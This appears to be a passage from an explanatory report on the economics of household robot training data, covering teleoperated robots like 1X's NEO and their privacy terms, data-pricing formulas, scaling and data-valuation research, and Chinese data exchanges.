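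A 1X employee who is steering NEO can see through its cameras and hear through its microphones. 1X uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's general abilities and safety, according to the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The FAQ also includes a promise not to sell the data or build a profile of the owner, and owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes the opt-out more narrowly, as covering certain kinds of collection and sharing. In the EU, the Data Act gives owners further rights over data from connected products.

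1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal that people who buy the company's humanoid robot, NEO, accept a "social contract", because "if we don't have your data, we can't make the product better" (as quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025)).

Owners have some control over the remote operators. An operator can't take over without the owner's approval, and rings on the robot's head change colour while someone is steering. Owners can set the hours when operators may take control and mark rooms as no-go zones, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X can also blur people so that the operator doesn't see them, but that doesn't mean it blurs them in the recordings it keeps for training.

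Refusing an operator and opting out of training are separate choices, and an owner gives up much more by refusing an operator. The Jerusalem Post reported that Børnich acknowledged operators would do most of the work at first, so a $20,000 robot would initially do little for an owner who turned them all away. Opting out of training while still accepting operators should take nothing from the owner immediately, if the opt-out covers everything the operator's session records.

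Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers declare that they have read and consent to the privacy policy when they pay the deposit, but 1X presents the full terms of sale only at the time of purchase. It refunds the deposit until 14 days after it invites the customer to order, so anyone who acts quickly can read the terms and still back out. As of November 2025, 1X's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to sell or transfer customers' information in a merger, a bankruptcy or a sale of assets, so its promise not to sell data may not hold if the company is sold. The policy also allowed disclosure to law enforcement, and to private parties in legal disputes.

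Households can also pay for a robot by the visit. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began sending remotely controlled humanoid robots to clean homes in July 2026, at $30 an hour for selected applicants (ABC7 New York's *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026)). It now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, and uses recordings of the visits to train models meant to replace the human pilots. A reporter for MIT Technology Review tried the service twice. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front steps, stalled repeatedly and left early, and Tau waived the fee. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over (Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026)). Tau has completed only a couple of hundred cleanings,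 so its customers are paying partly to help develop the product.

### Putting a price on data when no cash changes hands

A household that accepts a free or discounted service is still receiving something for its data. One way to estimate the price is to take what the household would otherwise have paid for the service, subtract what it did pay, and divide by the amount of usable recording:

$$p = \frac{V - m}{a\,h}$$

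Here $V$ is the ordinary price of the service, $m$ is the money the household pays, $h$ is the number of hours recorded, and $a$ is the share of the recording that passes review.

For a Shift cleaning, $m$ is zero and $h$ is about two. $V$ is harder to estimate. Moneywise writes that housekeeping in New York can cost $300 or more, but that probably buys a bigger job than two hours of cleaning, so I use $300 as a high value. For a low value, I use the $100 Tau charges for a single visit by two slow robots. On those assumptions, the household receives a service worth $50 to $150 per recorded hour. If 70 percent of the footage passes review, as on Mifeng's platform in 易's trial, that becomes $71 to $214 per accepted hour. Professional cleaners may well have a higher pass rate, which would lower these figures.

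Shift pays New Yorkers $20 an hour to film their chores. If they would have done those chores anyway, that rate is close to a pure price for home-use data. The free cleaning is worth 2.5 to 7.5 times as much per hour because it includes someone else's labour. However, a household that would never have paid $300 for a cleaner gets less than $300 worth of benefit from a free one.

Shift's own cost is what it pays for the cleaner's time, not the market price of a cleaning. If the two are similar, Shift spends $71 to $214 per accepted hour before any processing, while Chinese sellers charge $14 to $43 an hour for data recorded without a robot. At $43 a copy, Shift would have to sell the same hour five times to cover the higher figure. That may be possible, since it told customers that more than 40 AI laboratories train on its data. Shift may also count some of the cost as advertising, because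 the cleaning is a limited-time offer.

The formula doesn't work as well for NEO. 1X advertises one purchase price, with no discount for owners who share their data, so $V - m$ appears to be zero. Another way to value the data is by what 1X would have to pay for similar data elsewhere. Suppose an operator steers a NEO for one hour a day and every minute is as useful as the teleoperated data that sells in China for $71 to $143 an hour. A year's recordings would cost $26,000 to $52,000 to replace, more than the price of the robot. But 1X also has to pay the operator, and most days in a household look much like the day before. If only a tenth of the recording is useful, the replacement cost falls to between $2,600 and $5,200, less than a year's subscription at $5,988.

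| Arrangement | What the person at home receives per recorded hour | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mifeng's platform, basic rate | $2, before camera rent | 70 percent of footage passes review |
| Figure's Index, first four months | At least $2.90 on average | Uploads never ran faster than in August |
| Shift, filming one's own chores | $20 plus bonuses | Shift pays for every hour recorded |
| Shift, free cleaning | A service worth $50 to $150 | A similar visit costs $100 to $300 |
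| 1X's NEO | No cash or discount | Owners who opt out pay the same price |

### Whether the bargains are fair

One argument for these bargains is that nobody has to book a free cleaning, download Index or order a NEO. People who film at home can fit the work around children or another job, and they earn money from chores they would otherwise do for nothing. Shift has paid out more than $5 million to over 20,000 people, according to Tom's Guide, a modest average of roughly $250 each. Kilberg told Semafor that Shift wants to "democratize the AI economy", for example by letting people clean a neighbour's apartment for free and paying them for the recording.

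Companies also argue that customers get a better product, and Figure has test results to support this. In September 2026 it tested its Helix 2.5 model on household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes around San Francisco that the robot had never visited. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the same hardware with the same task data, but without pretraining on Index, succeeded in only 9 percent. Figure ran the tests blind, and none of the tasks made up more than 1.9 percent of the Index pretraining data. Contributors' footage therefore seems to help a robot work in unfamiliar homes. But the robot still failed in almost half of its attempts, and most contributors in Figure's 112 countries are unlikely to be early buyers of a humanoid robot.

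Critics can reply that people are selling something whose value they can't judge. A collector is paid once, but a data company can sell copies of the recording for years without giving the collector a share. That share might be small, because each clip is one of millions. A more serious problem is that the sale is hard to reverse. A household that regrets a Shift cleaning may be unable to get its footage removed, and deleting a video wouldn't undo the training of a model that had already used it. Visitors and relatives in the footage may never have consented.

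The companies also leave much of the risk with the people who have the least money. Mifeng's collectors pay to rent the camera and aren't paid for rejected minutes. Shift's customers have no claim on the company if a cleaner breaks something. Cleaners also have reason to object that each visit supplies training data for machines intended to do their job. Tau's cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, counters that few people want to do cleaning work, which has high turnover and a high risk of injury. But cleaners who depend on the income may still want to keep the work.

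The argument that people choose to share their data is most convincing for those who film their own chores for a known rate of pay, since they decide which rooms to show and can stop whenever they like. It is weaker for early owners of 1X's NEO, who have to admit remote operators to get much use out of a robot they have already paid for. 1X could strengthen its case by charging less to owners who share their data. Owners would then know how much money they gave up by opting out, and the difference between the two prices would be the first direct market price for a household's robot data.

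## How buyers can tell what data is worth to a model

A household can compare Shift's offer with the price of a cleaner, but buyers of recordings have no similar price to go by. The data is worth only as much as it improves their robot, which they can't see until a model has trained on it. Developers have begun to measure that improvement. Some train the same model on increasing amounts of data and test each version. Others estimate how much a seller's dataset, or even a single demonstration, contributed to a finished model.

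### What more hours of video achieve

The most detailed measurements for human video come from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA. It trained versions of one model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, then gave each version a small set of robot demonstrations for five tasks, including rolling up a shirt and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

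The team also measured how well each version predicted people's hand movements in 2,000 videos it hadn't trained on. The error fell in a regular way:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

Here $L$ is the average squared error and $D$ the number of hours of video. The line fits the five measurements almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9983$), but the constants and units can't all be right as printed. With $D$ in hours, the formula gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. If $D$ is in thousands of hours, the formula gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, which is more plausible. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002 in either case, because changing the units alters only the first constant.

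EgoScale's final model succeeded 54 percent more often than a model without pretraining. Besides a large video collection, the model had trained on 54 hours of matched human and robot recordings covering 344 tabletop tasks, so video alone didn't produce the gain. In a separate test, the team gave the robot one demonstration of a new task, along with 100 human demonstrations. The full model folded a shirt in 88 percent of attempts and unscrewed bottles in 55 percent, while versions that lacked either the video collection or the matched set failed. The matched set made up only about 0.25 percent of the training hours, so its share of the hours is a poor measure of its importance.

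More data often comes with more computation, which could explain part of such gains. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) controls for this by training every version for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller video sets where necessary, and keeping the robot data fixed. Performance improved with each increase in video, from zero to 7,831 hours, and the first quarter of the video brought substantial gains. Each version made only 20 attempts at each of four tasks, so the upward trend is more certain than the size of any single gain.

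NVIDIA's GR00T 2 extends the evidence to much larger amounts of data. This world-action model predicts both the coming camera images and the robot's movements, so it can learn from video that contains no robot commands. Its training data included about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks reportedly rose from 50 to 70 percent.

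At November's Chinese prices for data recorded without a robot, 403,000 hours would cost 40 to 121 million yuan. If the comparison started from no human video, each percentage point of progress would cost 2 to 6 million yuan. 易 doesn't give the starting amount, so the cost per point could be lower. NVIDIA also sells the chips that developers use to train on this video, so it has an interest in showing that more of it helps.

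### Why a flat hourly price misstates value

If error falls with the logarithm of hours, the benefit of one more hour is

$$-\frac{dL}{dD} = \frac{0.003}{D}$$

A developer with 20,000 hours therefore gains a twentieth as much from the next hour as a developer with 1,000. Zheng, Niu and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling of the data but not per hour. Each doubling helped about as much as the last but takes twice as many hours, so the tenth takes 512 times as many as the first.

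Buyers can put rough prices on this using EgoScale's completion scores, which rose by 41 points as the data grew twentyfold and closely tracked the prediction error. If the scores also rise with the logarithm of hours, each doubling of the data adds about 9.5 points. The table applies that rate to a purchase of 1,000 hours at 200 yuan an hour, the middle of the Chinese price range for such data.

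| Hours the buyer already has | Gain from 1,000 more hours (points) | Cost per point (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 21,000 |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 80,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.7 | 300,000 |

The same shipment is worth 14 times as much to the first buyer as to the last, so a seller who charges both 200 yuan is probably undercharging the first or overcharging the last.

A buyer can live with a flat price by choosing when to stop. Suppose one point of completion is worth $W$ yuan to a company and an hour of data costs $p$ yuan. At EgoScale's rate the next hour adds $13.7/D$ points, so buying makes sense until

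$$D^{*} = \frac{13.7\,W}{p}$$

At 200 yuan an hour, a company that values each point of the completion score at a million yuan would stop buying at about 68,500 hours, and one that values it at ten times as much would buy ten times the data. The formula isn't reliable for the second company, because the completion score would pass 100 percent well before 685,000 hours. But it helps explain why NVIDIA wants hundreds of thousands of hours while a small robot maker may have little use for them.

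Demonstrations on the buyer's own robot show a similar pattern on a tiny scale. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. According to 易, it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts without a demonstration. In *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's announcement of the model, Docca (2026) reports success rates of 71 percent after one demonstration per task and 95 percent after five. The first demonstration added 31 percentage points, and the next four added an average of six each. Five demonstrations take less than three minutes to record and cost at most 50 yuan at the top Chinese price for teleoperation. They are worth far more than that to a developer who has a model like GR00T 2, and much less to one starting from nothing.

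### What makes one hour worth more than another

The scaling curves treat all hours of data as alike. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the same basic model and varied the kind of human data it learned from. Their most direct test was whether human data could fill gaps in the robot's experience. After 300 robot demonstrations of putting objects in a basket, a two-armed robot succeeded in 60 percent of attempts with familiar objects, 10 percent with new objects and none in new surroundings. Adding human demonstrations that covered the missing conditions raised success to 60 percent with the new objects and 20 percent in the new surroundings. At least for a simple task, a hundred short recordings of the right objects can therefore greatly improve a robot's success with them.

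Human data could also replace some robot data. When the team cut the robot demonstrations of cloth folding from 300 to 100, performance dropped sharply, but adding 500 human demonstrations restored success to 80 percent in familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data was no longer enough. Success returned to 80 percent only after the team had trained the model on thousands of hours of human data from many other tasks, plus about 90 hours of robot data. The same 500 recordings were thus of little use to one version of the model and very valuable to another.

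Sun and colleagues also separated the effect of more hours from the effect of more tasks. They tested the models on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks scored out of 100. With 500 common tasks, increasing the data from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised the generalisation score from 5.0 to 7.8 and the score for long, multi-step tasks from 12.0 to 16.2. With 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours, the model scored 7.0 and 16.2 on the same measures and became worse at tasks that require precision. A buyer paying by the hour would have spent three times as much on the broader collection without getting better scores on these measures.

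All these scores are low, and small differences between them may be noise. Still, they give buyers reason to be wary of paying extra for data just because it is rare. Paying more for plumbing or hairdressing data makes sense if the buyer's robots will do that work, but a few rare tasks may do little for a robot that still struggles with common ones. On variety of places rather than tasks, Zheng, Niu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which new environments and objects kept improving a robot's performance, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping.

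The value of costly hand-movement labels also depends on the buyer's robot and model. Sun and colleagues used a robot with simple pincers and a model that could learn from images alone. Training on 15,000 hours of video without movement labels raised average success on RoboDojo from 3.15 to 9.45 percent. Further training on 12,000 labelled hours, plus the robot data, raised it only to 10.78 percent. EgoScale used a robot whose hands had 22 joints, and it did poorly on every task when the training labels covered only wrist movements and not fingers. It often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. A buyer with a robot like EgoScale's has good reason to pay for finger tracking, while a buyer with a setup like Sun and colleagues' might do better to spend the money on more video.

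Better modelling can substitute for data. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained video-prediction models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of recordings from the data company Mecka. The models received a person's movements and predicted what the camera would see. When the person's skeleton was also drawn onto each frame, a model trained on 1,000 hours placed the hands more accurately than a model trained on 30,000 hours without the skeletons. For a developer who only needs accurate hand placement, drawing skeletons replaces 29,000 hours of video, which would cost 2.9 to 8.7 million yuan at Chinese prices.

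The objects were much harder to predict than the hands. In one example, the best model placed the hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong throughout. A hundredfold increase in data raised the overlap between predicted and real objects by 0.10 to 0.14, on a scale where a perfect prediction would score about 0.90. The models still scored far below that level. Models trained on more data also used more computation, so the data alone may have contributed less. Buyers who want a robot to learn how cloth or paper behaves may get little from more of the same footage unless they also change how they train the model.

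### Dividing the gain among several sellers

A developer usually trains a model on data from many sources. One simple way to value a source is to retrain the model without it and measure how much worse the model performs. This method undervalues sources that overlap. If either of two sources can replace the other, removing only one makes no difference, so both appear worthless.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the datasets could arrive. In each order, a dataset gets credit for whatever it adds to those already there. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, write it as

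$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of $n$ sellers, $S$ is any group that leaves out seller $i$, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on that group's data.

Suppose vendors A and B sell identical collections of 100 hours each, and vendor C sells 20 hours of something different. A's or B's data alone is worth 10 to the buyer, and the two together are still worth 10. C's data always adds 6. The total is 16, and there are six possible orders:

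| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the buyer split the same 16 in proportion to hours, A and B would each get about 7.3 and C about 1.5. If the buyer instead valued each seller's data by leaving it out and measuring the loss, A and B would get nothing and C would get 6. Under the Shapley value, C gets 0.30 per hour, while A and B each get 0.05, because C's 20 hours contain something neither of them has.

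The Shapley value is a rule for dividing money after everyone has contributed, and it can be a poor guide to what to buy. If B's data adds nothing to A's, a developer who already owns A's should pay nothing for B's, even if a Shapley payment of 5 might look fair afterwards.

Computing the value exactly is also impractical for more than a few sellers, because in principle each possible group of sellers needs its own trained model. Three sellers form eight groups, counting the empty one, and 20 form more than a million. One pretraining run for EgoScale used 256 NVIDIA GB200 processors. Researchers instead sample some of the orders or use approximations that need less computation.

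Tamine and colleagues show that the calculation becomes simpler as the number of sellers grows. Under their assumptions, seller $i$'s value approaches

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{H_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad H_{n-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the seller's dataset and $\bar n$ the average size. The quantity $c_i$ measures how far the data differs from everyone else's in ways that improve the model, and it is negative for data that makes the model worse. Paying by the hour takes account of $n_i$ and treats $c_i$ as the same for every seller. The result assumes that a collection's usefulness depends on its mix of data and not on its total size, which leaves out the gains from sheer volume that EgoScale measured. It is better suited to comparing sellers in a large, established collection than to deciding how large the collection should be.

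### Scoring a single demonstration

Buyers may also want to know which demonstrations in a dataset help the model. Retraining the model once for every demonstration would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing each one.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply the idea to robots. They first train a model on all the demonstrations, then let the robot attempt the task several times and score each attempt 1 for success or −1 for failure. For each action $a'$ that the robot took in situation $s'$, they estimate how much a demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$ encouraged it:

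$$\Psi_a = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, M^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is its training error on the demonstrated action. The two gradients describe how changes to the parameters would affect each action. $M$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, adjusts for how sensitive that error is to each change. $\Psi_a$ is positive if learning from the demonstrated action makes the robot's later action more likely.

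The last step is to multiply these estimates by the score of the attempt, add them up for each demonstration and average over attempts. A demonstration ranks high if it encouraged actions in successful attempts and low if it encouraged actions in failed ones. The developer can then drop the lowest-ranked demonstrations and retrain. On RoboMimic, a standard set of simulated tasks, Agia and colleagues matched the best results for this type of model using less than 33 percent of the data, and they found similar gains on real robots. All the demonstrations they considered complete the task, so even a successful recording can harm a model.

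Scoring needs a standard of good behaviour, and repeated robot trials are a slow way to get one. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a few trusted demonstrations instead. Their method scores each moment of a recording by how closely its effect on the model matches that of the most similar trusted moment, then averages these scores across the recording. Selecting single moments produced too many near-identical grasps and lost other useful movements, so the method keeps or rejects whole recordings.

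In the simulated test, a robot arm had to put a drink can in the correct bin. The team mixed 100 successful recordings with 100 failed ones and used ten successful recordings as the trusted set. Models trained on the selected data beat those trained on data chosen by earlier methods by up to 23.2 percent in simulation and 30.0 percent on real robots. However, a dataset that is half failures is easy to improve, since a person watching the videos could remove most of the bad recordings. The team also gave the method the number of successful recordings to look for, which a buyer with a new dataset wouldn't know.

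*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended influence functions to models with billions of parameters that learn many tasks together. Ranking all the demonstrations in one list can favour a few tasks, so ATHENA accounts for each demonstration's effect on its own task and on the others. The method was tested in simulation on 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks, 9.34 hours in all. A model trained on the best-ranked half succeeded in 30.33 percent of attempts, effectively the same as the 29.43 percent for a model trained on all the data.

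The real-robot test covered six tasks and 720 demonstrations, or 6.9 hours. The robot succeeded in 68 percent of attempts when it trained on the best-ranked two-thirds of the demonstrations, compared with 60 percent when it trained on all of them. Each version made 150 attempts, so the gap is 12 successes and could be due to chance. The advantage over a random two-thirds, which gave 50 percent, is much more convincing. Selecting demonstrations by experts' ideas of quality did no better than random selection, at 47.3 percent.

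Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a demonstration can look good without helping the robot. This should worry buyers who pay for each accepted hour of recording, because platforms' checks mostly judge how a recording looks.

### Why these methods seldom set prices

To score a recording, the buyer needs the recording and a trained model. A seller that hands over the full dataset for testing gives away its product before the sale. Sharing a sample is safer for the seller, but the buyer then has to guess whether the rest is as good. If model performance rises logarithmically with the amount of data, the first few hours of a dataset will usually look more valuable than the later ones.

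The computation needed to score data is manageable for small datasets but substantial for large ones. ATHENA cut the scoring of its 9.34 simulated hours from 8,054.6 processor-hours to 25.7. If processing time grew in proportion to the data, scoring EgoScale's 20,854 hours would take about 57,000 processor-hours, on top of the training and robot trials.

Most shipments are too small for buyers to skip the scoring and test the robot with and without the new data. For a developer with 20,000 hours, another 1,000 might add 0.7 points, and detecting so small a difference reliably would take tens of thousands of pass-or-fail attempts with each version. Prediction error on held-out video is much easier to measure, and in EgoScale it tracked the robot's performance closely. Sun and colleagues still prefer to test on robots, because prediction error doesn't fully show which kinds of data help.

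Even an accurate score would apply to only one buyer, because it would depend on the robot's hands and tasks, the developer's existing data and the training method. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* lists as an open question how much of EgoScale's gain depends on a human-like hand. A marketplace that displayed a single value for a dataset would therefore mislead most buyers.

The score can also change quickly. In September, the best specialised model in Sun and colleagues' comparison on RoboDojo averaged about 20 out of 100. 易 reports that in November, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9 percent on the same benchmark. Such models can't yet fully replace robot training, partly because they are slow. In another simulated test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose an action. But if a general model can already plan a task, recordings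 that mainly teach planning lose value, though recordings that teach fast, precise handling may not.

Sellers would also adapt to any formula that determined their pay. In the example above, suppose A submits its 100 hours a second time under another company's name. Three identical datasets now share the 10, so each earns 3.33. A collects 6.67 and B's pay falls from 5 to 3.33, although the buyer has gained nothing. Software that detects duplicates would catch exact copies, but slightly altered ones are harder to find. The method in *Quality over Quantity* has a similar weakness, because a seller who learned which demonstrations the buyer trusts could submit imitations of them. Buyers would also be tempted to report lower scores, since they run the tests and would pay less.

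Valuation is easier to use after a developer has bought the data. The developer can then rank the recordings, discard those that hurt the model's performance and order more of the kind that helped. The seller learns what its data was worth indirectly, from the size of the next order.

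## Where robot data is traded: private contracts, exchanges and open releases

The value of a dataset depends on who is buying it, so robot data has no standard product or list price, and most deals are private. ResearchInChina's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence (EAI) Robot Data Industry Layout Research Report, 2026* (2026) reports that data-service firms mainly fill small custom orders and that no delivery standard dominates. China also has public exchanges that list all kinds of data. Local governments pay for robot training centres, and several companies give recordings away. These channels differ in who decides what to record, how much a buyer can see before paying, and who may use the data afterwards.

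### Recordings made to order

Under a custom contract, the buyer writes the specification, sometimes down to the lighting, according to ChinaTalk's findings in EconoTimes. The contracts are private, but Beijing's Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology publishes lists of wanted datasets, which give some idea of the terms. Its March 2026 list includes recordings of robot hands, with joint positions, images, 3D measurements and touch captured at least 30 times a second. The sensors' clocks must agree to within 16 milliseconds, about half the interval between two frames. Another dataset can contain at most 2 percent faulty data. A later list, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes a mixture of egocentric video, gripper recordings, teleoperation and simulation, with 99 percent of labels correct and all faces masked.

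Requirements have become stricter as orders have grown. Mifeng's head, Yao Maoqing, told 张 (2026) in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* that early customers could manage with phones and sports cameras, while newer ones start by asking for 10,000 sets of equipment. Yao, whose company sells that equipment, applies four tests to a recording: the activity has a real purpose, the frame rate is steady, someone can verify the measured positions, and the scenes vary. A buyer can check the first three on a few clips but can learn little from them about how much the scenes vary across the whole collection.

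Specifications also change during a project. Yuan Rizheng, founder of the Chinese data company EgoScale (unrelated to NVIDIA's research project of the same name), told Leiphone that customers revise their orders after delivery and then ask for something else, and that a vendor can't refuse. Each customer also wants a different format. One asks for files laid out like robot data, another for images cropped to 4:3, another for a lower resolution, and Yuan could list about 30 such details. Errors in these conversions were among the company's worst delivery problems.

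A buyer may also demand exclusive rights. If a seller expects to sell each hour of data to three other customers for 200 yuan apiece, it gives up 600 yuan by granting exclusivity, so the buyer should pay about four times the ordinary price. Many vendors probably don't get that much, given their weak bargaining position. Exclusivity also leaves the seller with less material for later work. Yuan's company begins each new project by checking how much of its existing data it can reuse, and it can't reuse recordings that belong to one customer.

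The buyer may get less than it pays for. Many data companies hire collectors through labour agencies that serve several clients. When an agency finishes filming for one company, it can offer the same workers and location to the next and film the same chores again. This doesn't breach the contract, because the second set of recordings is new, but a model learns almost nothing from it that it couldn't learn from the first. Yuan says that one major customer watched demonstrations from 40 or 50 suppliers and found that several had data that looked identical. Yuan's company recruits its own collectors and so benefits from this criticism, but agencies do have a clear incentive to reuse workers and locations. A buyer who wants data its rivals lack would need exclusive use of the places and people for a period, which costs more than exclusive use of the files.

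### How a buyer can judge data before paying

A customer who watches 50 demonstrations still doesn't know what the full datasets contain. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge the value of information without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. The problem is milder for robot data than for a secret formula, since a developer can't train a model by watching a video once. But a developer who receives the files for testing can train on them, and the seller would have trouble proving it.

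If buyers can't tell good data from bad, they will offer a price that reflects the average. Sellers of good data then can't cover their costs and leave the market, which lowers the average further. Trial purchases offer a way out. Suppose a buyer thinks a dataset is useful with probability $q$, in which case each hour is worth $V$, and otherwise worthless. The full order is $N$ hours at price $p$, and the buyer first pays for a trial of $k$ hours. If it completes the order only when the trial goes well, its expected gain is

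$$G = q\,N\,(V-p) - (1-q)\,k\,p$$

If a buyer wants 20,000 hours of data at 200 yuan an hour, and the data has a 30 percent chance of being worth 300 yuan an hour and is otherwise worthless, buying it all at once loses 2.2 million yuan on average. Testing 200 hours first, and buying the rest only if they prove useful, turns this into an expected gain of 572,000 yuan, because a failed trial costs only 40,000 yuan.

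Yuan Yuguang, founder of Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley seller of egocentric video, told TMTPost that the first order, from a leading American AI company in 2025, was for 200 hours. Volume reached 20,000 hours later that year and 200,000 by early 2026. The company also grades recordings by its confidence in the hand tracking and labels, and matches the grades to each customer's requirements. Grading reduces the buyer's risk only if the buyer trusts the grades, and repeat orders give the seller a reason to grade honestly.

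The formula assumes that the trial is typical of the rest, but a seller can fill the trial with its best 200 hours. A buyer can guard against this by drawing clips at random from the whole collection. If it checks 149 of them and finds no faults, it can be 95 percent confident that the share of faulty clips is below 2 percent, the limit in the Beijing list. At AgiBot's average clip length, watching 149 clips takes less than half an hour.

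Checking frame rates and label accuracy is far cheaper than measuring whether the data improves a robot, which may take tens of thousands of attempts. That probably explains why specifications cover those properties, while the buyer bears the risk that even flawless data won't help its model.

### What a listing on a Chinese exchange means

An independent rating could spare each buyer some of this checking. China's data exchanges, mostly set up by local governments, offer such services as well as a place to trade. In 2020 China classed data as a factor of production, alongside land and labour, and it has since encouraged companies to list their data. The Shenzhen Data Exchange confirms a seller's rights, reviews legal compliance, sets up pricing and matches buyers with sellers, according to Lee's *Xunce linked up with a state-run exchange*. A company generally registers its data product,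 has its legal status and quality reviewed, and then lists it for sale.

PaXini, a Chinese robot company, listed its OmniSharing DB on the Beijing International Big Data Exchange in August 2025. GMT8 Press' *The first domestic intelligent dataset product is listed* (2025) reports that it was the first Chinese dataset for humanoid robots on the exchange and received a quality score of 98.05 and an A rating. Such a score may help a buyer rule out broken files, but it can't show how much the data would improve that buyer's robot. PaXini also claimed to collect 200 million "pieces" of data a year, which is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a piece.

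None of those steps is a sale, but Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data Export "Breaks the Ice", PaXini Secures First Deal* describes a cross-border deal for the same dataset. PaXini presents the deal as the first of its kind in China. Gasgoo blames regulation, security assessments and missing standards for the lack of earlier exports. The deal is better evidence of demand than the score, though one transaction can't establish a market price.

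The dataset mentioned earlier that was listed on a Jiangsu exchange is tiny by comparison, with 25,000 clips of about ten seconds each, or about 69 hours in total. If the clips were recorded by teleoperation, they would sell for about 35,000 to 69,000 yuan at November's prices, and fees for legal and quality reviews could take much of that. A company might still list such a dataset for publicity or to obtain an official record of its claim to the data.

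Figures for the exchanges as a whole also mix listings, registrations and sales. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, estimate in *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) that the share of Chinese data deals going through official exchanges, or registered with them, rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. They put the whole market at more than 200 billion yuan a year, so a fifth would be at least 40 billion. But four of the largest exchanges, in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing, reported only about 10 billion yuan in total in 2023. Smaller exchanges and a year's growth could explain some of the gap, and much of the rest may be deals that companies negotiated privately and then registered.

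The Beijing exchange shows how uncertain the totals are. The Commission puts its cumulative trades at 4.5 billion yuan by June 2024. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025) puts the total at nearly 10 billion by the end of that year. Either the exchange traded more in those six months than in its first three years, or the two figures count different things. Neither total separates out robot data.

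The Commission concludes that companies in China still transfer data mainly through bilateral agreements. It says that listings on local exchanges are often duplicated and of low quality, and that private technology companies are reluctant to share data that gives them an advantage. JD.com has launched its own exchange for embodied AI data. This exchange may attract more robot companies than the state exchanges do, because JD.com also buys and collects such data, though rivals may hesitate to show their best recordings to a competitor.

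### Tokens and loans against data

In April 2026 Xunce, a listed Chinese company that sells data systems to businesses, announced a partnership with the Shenzhen exchange. They plan to expand a system in which companies trade data as "tokens" and can record it on their balance sheets. The tokens appear to be standard units of data usage, like the units in which AI companies bill for text. Xunce is moving from project fees and subscriptions to charging by usage. The partners also plan to develop data standards for robotics, self-driving cars and smart devices. Xunce's shares rose 15.61 percent in the first session after the announcement, but Lee reported no completed trades and advised investors to be cautious.

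Charging by use could ease the seller's problem, because a customer could try a little data for a small fee. But this is harder to do for robot training than for a chatbot, because developers usually copy a dataset to their own computers and train on it repeatedly, so the exchange can't track how often they use it. Charging by use would work better if developers trained on computers that the exchange or a partner controlled. Charging by token would also have the main weakness of charging by the hour, since the thousandth recording of a shirt being folded could contain as many tokens as the first.

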